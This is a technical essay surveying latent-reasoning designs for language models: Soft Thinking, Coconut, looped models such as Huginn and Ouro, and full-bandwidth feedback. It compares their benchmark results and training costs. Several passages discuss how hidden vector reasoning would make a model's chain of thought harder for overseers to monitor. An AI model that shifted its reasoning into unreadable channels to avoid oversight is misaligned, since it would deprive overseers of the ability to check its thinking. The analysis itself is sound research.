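Supporters of latent reasoning often point out that humans can think without language. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites research by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and others suggesting that much human reasoning uses different brain regions from language. Some people also report having no inner monologue. Peter Langland-Hassan and colleagues (2015) found no correlation between impaired inner speech and executive function or attention, but studies of this kind tend to be small. With a dozen participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study that size could easily miss a real link.

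On the other hand, many people find it hard to stop thinking in words, and most use paper for long calculations. Neither observation is strong evidence about transformers, because signals in the brain can loop between regions for as long as a thought takes. A person with no inner monologue can therefore still build on earlier steps silently, while a transformer that writes nothing down gets only one pass through its layers.

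### What the cache already passes on

The bandwidth calculation leaves out the cache of keys and values, which later passes can read in addition to the token. In a 100-layer model with keys and values as wide as the residual stream, each token adds 26 million bits to the cache, 200 times the size of the final vector. Many models have caches about one-eighth as large to save memory, but each token still adds about 25 times the size of the final vector.

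However, lower layers can't use results cached at higher layers. If a 100-layer model finds at layer 80 that an approach to a proof is promising, for a reason that is hard to put into words, it has only 20 layers left to build on that result.

Text therefore limits how many consecutive steps can build on a finished thought, not how much a model can remember. The loss is serious only when a problem needs many such steps in a row and the intermediate results are hard to put into words. Difficult research may well involve many such problems, but we can't infer how many from the figure of 7,900.

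### How tokens limit the build-up of errors

A narrow channel can also be an advantage, because it can remove small errors. Copying a cassette tape adds hiss each time, but a computer can copy a file thousands of times without loss because it rounds every signal to a 0 or a 1. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) argues that tokens do the same for reasoning. If a small error in the final vector doesn't change which token the model chooses, the next pass starts from the same token it would have without the error. If the model instead passes the vector itself to the next step, it passes on the error too.

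They give a formula for the error after M steps of latent reasoning:

expected squared error = dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

Here d is the length of the vector, σ² is the variance of the noise that each step adds to each number, and L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch the distance between two states. If L is 1.1, the squared error after 100 steps can reach about 900 million times what a single step adds. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times that amount. Both figures are upper limits, because a step may stretch some errors by less than L.

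Zou and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate in either case, but an error that levels off at about five times a single step's noise could be harmless. The important question is whether training produces steps that amplify or damp errors. Their corresponding theorem for text is also weaker than it looks, because it states that small errors never change the result but defines a small error as one that doesn't change the chosen token. The theorem also leaves out the cache, which can carry small errors forward in an ordinary model too.

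Experiments show that errors do accumulate to some extent. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) studies a model that reasons about images through a series of vectors, and compares each vector with the one the model should have produced. On a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction, the first vector scored 0.484 and the seventh 0.430. When the researchers supplied the correct vectors for the first six steps, the seventh scored 0.478. Accumulated errors explain most of the decline along the chain, but the much bigger problem was that even the first vector was far off.

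Including some text seems to make reasoning in vectors more robust. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that lets a model mix written tokens with vectors. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden states, this model held up better on school maths problems than one that used only vectors. The tokens it wrote were disproportionately numbers, for which an exact value matters most.

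By contrast, *CoLT* (2026) reports that blurred images and misspelt questions reduced a latent reasoner's accuracy less than a text reasoner's. But that noise was in the input, and a model that copes well with noisy input could still let its own mistakes build up as it reasons.

Error correction is a reason to use discrete symbols, but those symbols don't have to be English. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), researchers randomly corrupted a model's internal state during training so it would learn to find and repair mistakes. That state consists of discrete values, but it isn't a written chain of thought. A developer worried only about errors could give a model an invented vocabulary that nobody could read.

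### Soft Thinking

A cheap way to test whether a model can use what a token leaves out is to send back more of it without retraining the model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, did this with the token probabilities. Normally, the software picks one token and looks up its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the first layer. Soft Thinking adds together the embeddings of the likeliest tokens, each weighted by its probability:

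next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next pass receives a 60–40 blend of the two embeddings. This is meant to let the model explore both options at once instead of committing too early. The model still writes its final answer in ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues justify this with an approximation. The probability of an answer is an average over every chain of thought the model might write, which would take far too long to calculate. They replace the average of the model's responses to many tokens with its response to the average token. The two are equal only if the model's response is linear in its input, which a transformer doesn't guarantee.

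The tests covered QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. On four maths and science benchmarks, the models' average accuracy rose by 2.5, 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points respectively, and the chains of thought that led to correct answers were 12–22% shorter. On three coding benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the chains that led to correct answers were 16–19% shorter.

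These gains are fragile. About two thirds of QwQ's 2.5 points came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where Soft Thinking solved 25 and ordinary text solved 23 on average. Zhang and colleagues also added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for long enough, and reported results for the settings that worked best. Without Cold Stop, QwQ with Soft Thinking scored 73.3% on AIME and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 76.9% and 62.0% for ordinary text. Cold Stop may therefore account for the whole improvement on these two benchmarks.

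They also tried feeding QwQ's final vector straight back in, as Coconut does. This preserved all the information in the vector, but QwQ hadn't been trained to use it, so it solved nothing and ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens every time.

### A single line of thought

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks in maths, science and coding. The table gives average scores in percent, calculated from the paper's individual scores because three of its printed averages don't match them.

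| Model | Text, sampled at random | Text, always the likeliest token | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampled text on all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps that QwQ produced on AIME problems. At each step, they gave the model the blend, then only its most likely token, then only the second most likely. The model's predictions after the blend were nearly identical to those after the most likely token, and often had almost nothing in common with those after the second most likely one.

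This result is less surprising because QwQ usually gives one next token nearly all the probability, so most blends would have been close to a single token anyway. To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues ran a further test on steps where the top two tokens led to different lines of thought, setting the weights to 60% and 40% by hand. They then translated the model's intermediate vectors into tokens, layer by layer. Both lines of thought were visible in the first two or three layers, but the 60% token dominated deeper in the model, so the model in effect dropped the other line within a single pass.

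Soft Thinking thus behaves almost as if it always picked the most likely token, which tends to make text generic and repetitive. Adding random noise to the probabilities before blending sometimes gives a different token the largest weight. With noise, Soft Thinking beat sampled text by about 1 to 1.6 points, so the blends may carry a little useful information. But much of the recovery came from restoring the randomness that ordinary sampling already provides. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that, in theory, randomness also lets text reasoning estimate certain counts efficiently, while latent reasoning is better at parallel computation.

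### Why blends collapse

Follow-up work in 2026 mostly supports the single-thread finding. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual blends with their most likely tokens and found that QwQ's internal vectors barely changed, with an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1. But they found several options coexisting in small models that learned to reason in vectors from scratch. In Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, the tendency to settle on one token grew gradually during pre-training. That makes sense, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting the single next token.

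Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, gave a language model a blend of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for the colour. A model that preserved the blend would have given red a probability of 50%. The actual probability, averaged over several versions of the test, was 99.5%.

He then compared eight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families with untrained copies of the same designs. On his scale, 1 means the model preserves a two-word blend exactly, and 0 means it treats the blend as whichever word has the larger share. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.63, and the largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.13. Their untrained copies scored 0.82 and 0.61. If this pattern continues, blending will work even worse in the much larger models that leading developers build.

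Backour also shows that blends can collapse even if every layer handles them perfectly. Let u be the balance between tokens A and B, running from −1 for pure B to +1 for pure A. In the simplest case, where neither token has a built-in advantage, each step changes the balance as follows:

next u = tanh(L × u / 2)

In this formula, L measures how much the model's predictions after A differ from its predictions after B. If L is above 2, the majority grows. With L at 4, a 55–45 split becomes 60–40 after one step, 82–18 after three and 97–3 after five. If L is below 2, every split drifts towards 50–50, and after a few steps the model can't distinguish a blend that began at 70–30 from one that began at 30–70. L was mostly above 2 in the two models for which he measured it along chains of 50 steps. The work is a single-author preprint about preserving blends, and it doesn't test whether a trained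 latent reasoner solves problems better.

Training might teach a model to use blends. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, a paper from Meta, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters while they reasoned in noisy blends. These models did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens when given one attempt per maths problem, and solved more problems on average when given 32, which suggests they had kept a wider range of approaches. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning on blends can beat training on ordinary tokens.

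However, Butt and colleagues got their best results when the models trained on blends went back to ordinary tokens to solve the test problems. Blending helped during training by encouraging the models to explore, but passing the extra information from step to step brought no benefit afterwards. A developer could adopt this method and still release a model that reasons entirely in text.

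## Models that reason in vectors, and how well they work

Most of the blending experiments used models that had only read one definite token at a time, so their poor results are weak evidence about models trained to receive vectors. Researchers have built several such models since 2024. In some, the vector replaces the written word, while in others it accompanies the word or stays inside a loop that finishes before the model picks a word.

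### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known design, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model reads the question and then a marker that starts latent reasoning. At each step after that, the model takes its own final vector as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, six in the main tests, a second marker ends the latent reasoning and the model writes its answer in words.

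Training is the hard part. As Zou and colleagues point out, developers can't train a model to reproduce the correct vector for a reasoning step, because nobody knows what that vector would be. Hao and colleagues instead start from written solutions and remove the steps one at a time. Given a solution with steps A, B and C, the model first learns to write all three. Then one or two vectors replace A, and the model learns to write B and C after them. Next, vectors replace both A and B, and this continues until only the answer is left in words. Training scores the model only on the remaining words, so the vectors can hold whatever helps the model produce those words, even if it isn't what the deleted sentences said.

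The experiments tested GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles (ProntoQA and ProsQA). Each puzzle gives rules about invented creatures, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must work out what follows. ProsQA requires more planning than ProntoQA because it has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's counts include its six vectors.

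| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write its steps | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| To answer directly | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's stages, but nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Coconut's stages, with a meaningless "pause" token for each vector | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
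| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |

The vectors had little to do with Coconut's logic results, which are what people usually mean when they cite it as evidence for neuralese. Coconut matched or beat written reasoning on those puzzles with far fewer tokens, but a model that went through the same training stages and then answered with no vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA, and one with pause tokens scored 96.6% (fourth and fifth rows). Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be what limits a model on these puzzles. Written reasoning was also a weak baseline on ProsQA, since the model that wrote its steps did barely better than the one that answered directly.

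This also weakens the researchers' most interesting claim, that Coconut explores several paths at once. They stopped the model partway through a puzzle and looked at which creature it would have named next. After one vector, its most likely choice had a probability of only 33%, and after two, it gave 87% to a creature on a different branch. The model had evidently kept more than one path available. Yet a model without these vectors solved nearly as many puzzles, so this ability can't explain much of the score.

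Results on GSM8K are better evidence that a model can compute with vectors. Coconut beat the version with pause tokens by 10 points, and its accuracy rose as the number of vectors per written step increased from zero to one to two. It was still 9 points less accurate than writing the steps out, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have chosen text. Without the training stages, Coconut did worse than answering directly, so it needed written reasoning to learn from.

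The hidden chains were also very short. If Hao and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, six vectors and the final answer took seven passes. By Arike's count, that is about 420 serial operations, fewer than Qwen3-235B performs in a single pass. Coconut demonstrated the mechanism of neuralese, but its hidden computation was no deeper than that of an ordinary modern model.

### Running the same layers again

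Looped transformers can learn without written solutions. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of ordinary data. Its first layers turn the text into vectors, a middle block processes them repeatedly, and the last layers pick the next token. The researchers varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose how much computation to use for each token.

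*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looped models, reports that Huginn improved on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops. At 50 loops, Huginn does about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters, but that doesn't mean it performs like one. Geiping and colleagues call their work a proof of concept because they trained only one model at scale.

They also found that the looped vector tends to end up in the same place wherever it starts. This suggests that the loop damps disturbances, which is the harmless case in Zou and colleagues' formula.

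Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used much more training data, training their Ouro models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers four times, with the output of each run as the input to the next, and has no separate first and last layers outside the loop. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), which evaluates the released models, reports that the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 48. The developers made the larger model by doubling the smaller model's stack and training it further.

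Ouro also learns when to stop looping. During the main training, the model predicts the next token after every loop, and a small component called a gate determines how much each prediction counts. The developers then freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, based on how much one more loop would improve the prediction. When Ouro is in use, the gate can make it stop looping early on an easy token.

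Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks. This is a large saving in memory but a smaller one in computation, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10 billion once. Their controlled experiments suggest that the loops help the model combine facts but don't help it store more of them, as one would expect, since a loop adds steps but no parameters.

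By 2026 developers were releasing looped models for practical use. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs its whole stack of layers twice. In the developers' experiments, two passes gave the best trade-off. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains that the model has 22 layers, was trained on 28 trillion tokens, and gained very little from more than two passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B clearly beats its predecessor on benchmarks, but the developers also changed the training data, so the loop accounts for only part of the improvement.

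Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released the larger Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes 24 layers in four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once and the two middle blocks run three times each, so each token goes through the equivalent of 48 layers. The model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for any one token, or 5.4 billion if those in the repeated blocks are counted each time they run. The company reports that the model scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and says this puts it ahead of other open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

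Thinking Machines also built a research version with a variable number of loops and tested it without a written chain of thought. Going from one loop to three raised its time horizon from 16 seconds to 37. If the research version has the same layout as the released one, doubling the layers slightly more than doubled the horizon. Looping therefore lets a model do more silent reasoning, but 37 seconds is far shorter than the many hours METR has measured for leading models that reason in text. Those models are much larger and were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

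The company found that more loops made the written reasoning shorter, though it judged the text still readable. Raschka similarly says that loops may reduce the need for a chain of thought, much as a larger model does, but don't suppress it.

Whether extra loops keep helping seems to depend on the task. The Inkling research version was trained with at most five loops but kept improving up to 10 on a test of consecutive logical operations. Huginn's gains up to 50 loops were also on reasoning benchmarks. Nanbeige's developers wanted a good general model for a given budget and found little reason to go past two loops. A long logic puzzle mostly requires doing one step after another, while most of what a general model does also depends on knowledge that loops can't supply.

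### An invented vocabulary

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, in which the model still reasons in tokens, but ones that don't correspond to words. The developers add these new tokens to the model's vocabulary. The model reads a question, writes a limited number of the new tokens between two markers, and then answers in ordinary language.

Since the new tokens start out meaningless, the model has to learn a use for them. In the first part of training, it repeatedly sees a full written solution, proposes a sequence of abstract tokens, and learns from that sequence. In the second part, it learns to produce such sequences from the question alone. As with Coconut, written reasoning guides the model only during training.

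This design might shorten reasoning chains, because a few tokens with specialised meanings could replace a long passage of English, most of which is there for grammar and flow. But it doesn't widen the text bottleneck. With 64 new tokens, for example, each would carry at most 6 bits, less than an ordinary token can. A developer who adopted the design would therefore lose readability without gaining the high-bandwidth channel that supporters of neuralese usually want. An observer could still record and alter the tokens, as with private shorthand.

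### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, took a less drastic approach than Coconut's. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, kept the ordinary chain of thought and added a vector to it. After each forward pass, the model picks a token as usual. The next pass then receives both the token and the final vector from the pass before, combined as follows:

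next input = (W₁ × previous final vector) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token embedding)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token thus determines how much of each entry in the transformed vector reaches the next pass. If an entry is 4 and the token's multiplier for it is 0.25, the next pass receives 1. These steps add less than 1% to the arithmetic in a forward pass.

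Feedback would normally prevent training on all positions in a text at once, because each position needs the final vector from the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate this position-by-position process by running the model over the whole text two or three times. The first run has no feedback. In each later run, every position receives the vector that the position before it produced in the previous run. With three runs, a vector can influence positions up to two steps ahead.

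In use, though, the feedback continues for thousands of steps. A model trained with only one or two runs per batch became unstable when the researchers repeated the feedback more than twice. Giving three runs to 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the vectors then stayed stable after 1,000 repetitions. The researchers say they don't know exactly why three is enough. At least in this design, whether errors grow or fade depends on a small detail of training and isn't inherent to reasoning in vectors.

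Because ordinary training made up the first 75% of most runs, a developer could start from a partly trained standard model and add feedback late. The largest experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows its scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. GSM8K and MATH-500 are maths benchmarks, and HumanEval and MBPP are coding benchmarks. Training the feedback model in the table took 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary model on the same text. The averages are calculated from the four scores.

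| 1-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 52.4 |
| Feedback model, feedback switched off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Feedback while answering | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 |
| Feedback while reading the prompt and answering | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 |

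These scores depend on the vectors, unlike Coconut's logic results. The model does no better than an ordinary one trained on the same text when feedback is switched off. Turning feedback on raises the average score by 2 points, or by more than 3 if the model also processes the prompt a second time with feedback.

The fairest comparison would be with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, which means about 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't train one, but interpolating between their ordinary models suggests it would have averaged around 51, about 1 to 2 points below the feedback model. Individual scores are also noisy. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a score near 47% has a standard error of about 2 points. Before instruction tuning, feedback didn't consistently improve scores on that benchmark.

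Feedback often made the reasoning shorter when the model worked without examples. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the tuning taught the model to imitate solutions by ordinary models, which had to write everything down. If so, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts could shorten the reasoning further, but they haven't tried it.

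Wang and colleagues describe the design as adding no depth, which is true of the total, since generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the layers with or without feedback. But feedback connects those passes through a channel that nobody can read. Their model has 24 layers, or about 120 serial operations per token by Arike's count, so it crosses his threshold of 10,000 after 84 tokens and Roger's threshold of 100,000 after 834. The larger Ouro model reaches only 960 serial operations with all four loops, provided its cache keeps the loops separate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

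### Stricter tests

Two groups published further tests of latent feedback in November 2026, and both found smaller benefits than the early results suggested.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, tested the full-bandwidth design on three models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters. In the largest, average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 45.1% to 46.3%. The improvement in predicting text was about the same at all three sizes, though they cover a narrow range. These models use only a small share of their parameters for each token (162 million in the largest), fewer than Wang and colleagues' model uses.

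Xiong and colleagues calculated that an ordinary model would need 18% more text to match the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Running the last quarter of training twice takes about 25% more computation, so the developer would have done slightly better to train the ordinary model for longer. Wang and colleagues had claimed that feedback was equivalent to training on roughly 50% more text.

Xiong and colleagues also found a problem that would matter in a chatbot. Wang and colleagues had trained their model partly on documents whose opening was processed without feedback, to prepare it for the switch from a user's prompt to its own answer. This training made the model worse at predicting text, cancelling about three quarters of the gain from feedback. Without this training, the model did worse than an ordinary one on a test that switched back and forth repeatedly, as a conversation does. The 18%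 figure comes from that version.

They were promoting a rival design, in which every layer can read the outputs of deeper layers from the previous position. It did better, with an average of 47.0% and a benefit equivalent to 38% more text, and it handled the switching. In their experiments, feedback also worked better from a layer about three quarters of the way up the stack than from the final layer, perhaps because the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, which the next pass already receives.

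Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared feedback models with ordinary models that were given the same total computation by training them on the same text more times. They tuned both kinds of model separately at each size, from 60 million to 778 million parameters. Their feedback models add the transformed vector to the token's embedding instead of passing it through a gate, a simpler method that Xiong and colleagues found works better.

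Feedback reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance when there was plenty of text for the model's size. With 400 unique tokens per parameter and a budget of two passes through the text, the saving was 44–48%. With 12.5 tokens per parameter, feedback required 8% more computation. The break-even point for a single pass was about 75 tokens per parameter. The typical recent model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on about 1,000, well above that point.

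Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all those savings assume a fixed model size. By their fitted formula, feedback improves a model as much as adding 10–19% more parameters would, but it raises the computation needed for training by 20–27%. In every case to which they fitted the formula, a developer free to choose the size could get a better result by using the same computation to train a larger ordinary model. The larger model would cost more to run afterwards, so a company might still prefer feedback for a product with many users. A saving in running costs, however, is not evidence that text holds models back from reasoning they could otherwise do.

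Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues had models write long chains of thought, where the ability to carry unfinished thoughts from step to step should help most. Huang and colleagues measured how well models predict text and how much probability they give to correct answers, while Xiong and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and short answers. Wang and colleagues' maths and coding results come closer to testing this, and their gains there were still only a few points.

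### From small models to the frontier

The table compares the designs by scale, by what the researchers measured them against, and by whether more hidden steps kept helping.

| Design | Largest version | Compared with | Effect of more hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | The same model writing its steps | Maths improved up to two vectors per written step |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion parameters, 800 billion tokens | Itself with fewer loops | Reasoning improved with up to 50 loops |
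| Ouro | 2.6 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens | Other developers' models of up to 12 billion | Built for four loops |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | About 3 billion parameters, 28 trillion tokens | A standard transformer | Little gain beyond two |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion in use | Other open models | Logic improved up to 10 loops |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | The same model without feedback | One extra reading of the prompt gave most of the gain |

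Developers have tested looping at a much larger scale than feedback. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Nanbeige4.2-3B, with its two passes, needed about 10²⁴ operations. Wang and colleagues' longest run needed about 3.6 × 10²¹, or about 1/280 as many. The October 2025 post on OpenBrain describes a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations as feasible. That is 2,000 times as many as Nanbeige4.2-3B needed and more than 500,000 times as many as Wang and colleagues' longest run.

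The best comparisons use the smallest models. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), for instance, reports controlled comparisons of looped designs with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 155 billion tokens. Ouro and Inkling are larger, but their headline claims are based on comparisons with models that other developers trained on different data. A good score could therefore come from better data as easily as from the loop.

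Huang and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 271 million parameters, then used it to predict the performance of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. For a 100-billion-parameter model with 100 different tokens per parameter and a budget of two readings, the formula predicts that an ordinary transformer of the same size would need 1.83 times the computation to match feedback. The figure is 1.41 if the benefit doesn't grow with size, and their smaller models couldn't settle whether it does. The accurate prediction at nearly three times the size of the largest fitted model is reassuring, but 100 billion parameters is more than 300 times that size. A larger ordinary model would also remain the stronger alternative.

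These results don't give leading developers a strong reason to replace written reasoning. Looping works well enough to be used in released products, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a form of it, but those models still write out their reasoning. Two other designs pass vectors from one step to the next. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on the only task where the vectors clearly mattered, and the full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written reasoning and does slightly better than text alone.

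The published results don't rule out a larger benefit in a frontier model, whose final vector may contain much more than that of a 1-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues expect this, but say they lacked the resources to find out which form of feedback works best at scale. Large companies have those resources, and because feedback can start late in training, they could try it on a model they were already building. Researchers at ByteDance have published a closely related design called Recycler. The experiment most relevant to neuralese would be to train a model with this kind of feedback on hard problems, using long reinforcement learning, and see whether its reasoning moved from the text into the vectors. Xiong and colleagues leave long-form generation after post-training to future work, and Wang and colleagues' proposals for reinforcement learning are still untested.

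## The costs of training and running models that do not reason in text

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that leading companies had kept reasoning in text because training a neuralese model would be so inefficient. The size of the inefficiency depends on the design. Running some layers twice requires little beyond the extra arithmetic, but there is still no efficient way to train a model that reasons for thousands of steps in vectors alone.

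### Training on a whole text at once

When a developer trains a model on existing text, the text already contains the correct next token for every position. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the model can predict token 2 from token 1 and token 900 from the 899 before it at the same time, because it doesn't have to wait for its own output. Layer 1 needs only the tokens, and each later layer needs only the results from the layer before it, so every layer can process all 1,000 positions together. A 100-layer model therefore processes the text in one pass of 100 consecutive steps, one per layer.

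If each position also needs the final vector from the position before it, the model can't start on position 2 until it has run position 1 through all 100 layers. Processing 1,000 positions then takes 1,000 passes one after another, or 100,000 consecutive layer-steps.

The amount of arithmetic is about the same either way, but the chips are mostly idle in the second case. To process a single token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it could process thousands of tokens with the same fetch in little extra time. Training on many texts together uses some of the idle capacity, but a developer can usefully combine only a limited number in one update.

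Wang and colleagues point out that keeping information from flowing back down the layers of an ordinary transformer saves time in training but not in use, because the model has to generate its answer one token at a time anyway. Allowing feedback between positions therefore adds almost no time when the model is running, and nearly all the extra time goes into training.

### Loops keep the positions parallel

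Recurrent depth repeats layers at each position, but all positions can still be processed in parallel. Running a 100-layer stack twice on 1,000 tokens takes two consecutive passes, for a total of 200 layer-steps. This doubles the arithmetic, but the chips stay busy because each pass covers the whole text at once.

*InfuseLoop* (2026) describes a looped model that also passes vectors between positions. Each loop receives vectors that shallower loops produced at the previous position. Because information moves only from shallower loops to deeper ones, the software can finish one loop for every position before starting the next loop, and the model performs exactly the same computation in training as in use.

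If a developer can process a text exactly in two parallel passes, no chain of hidden reasoning in that text can be longer than two passes. To make vectors build on each other for thousands of steps, a developer has to process the positions in order or train on an approximation. Some recurrent models, such as Mamba, avoid this choice by making each step linear, which lets software combine many steps into one. Developers usually add ordinary transformer layers to make up for what linear steps can't represent.

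The full-bandwidth transformer approximates the exact chain with two or three parallel runs. In one schedule, 75% of training batches got one run, 22% got two and 3% got three, so training took 0.75 + 0.44 + 0.09 = 1.28 times the usual computation. Huang and colleagues use a version that takes less computation because it computes no gradients for the extra run. By the standard estimate in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a forward pass takes a third of ordinary training computation, and the backward pass takes the rest. Huang and colleagues make an extra forward pass in 85% of updates, which would add 28% to training computation, but their actual overhead is 20–27% because the extra pass skips the output layer.

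This greatly weakens the objection about parallel training, as long as two or three runs approximate the exact chain well enough. Wang and colleagues suspect that the runs agree so quickly partly because the token at each position stays fixed and only the vector changes. A model that had replaced its tokens with vectors would have no fixed tokens. Their result is encouraging for designs that keep text and add vectors, but it doesn't show that the same shortcut would work for a long chain of vectors alone.

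### Gradients through long chains

Training software calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's error. In a recurrent model, it traces that effect back through every step, multiplying each time by how much the step enlarges or shrinks a change. If every step enlarges a change by 1%, 1,000 steps enlarge it about 21,000 times, and the updates to the weights become very unstable. If every step shrinks it by 1%, about 1/23,000 of it is left after 1,000 steps, and the model learns almost nothing from the early steps. The software also has to keep each step's intermediate results in memory until it has traced back through that step.

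*Truncated backpropagation* limits both problems by tracing back only a fixed number of steps. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Huginn's developers trained the model with an average of about 32 loops but traced back through only the last 8, so memory use did not grow with the number of loops.

The drawback is that training can't credit something the model did in loop 3 for a benefit in loop 30. This probably mattered little for Huginn, whose vector tends to converge to the same value wherever it starts, so the early loops have little effect on the result. It would matter more for a long plan, where a bad decision at the start can ruin everything after it.

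Even with truncation, Huginn's first two full-scale training runs failed. In the first, the model's internal vectors for different tokens became more alike with each loop until they were all the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the vector from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. Every method the developers tried for normalising the vectors had worked at small scale. They fixed the full-scale problems on the third attempt by changing the normalisation method and cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its original value.

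That pattern is worrying for a company deciding whether to risk a frontier training run on a new architecture, because cheap tests may not reveal the failure and a failed run at that scale would waste a great deal of money. Nanbeige's developers also found that more than two passes made training less stable, according to Raschka.

### How long a training run can take

A training run is a series of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. However many chips a company has, an update takes at least as long as running one text through the model and computing the gradients. More chips can process more texts per update, which gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights. But beyond a point called the *critical batch size*, the estimate is already so accurate that adding more texts hardly improves it.

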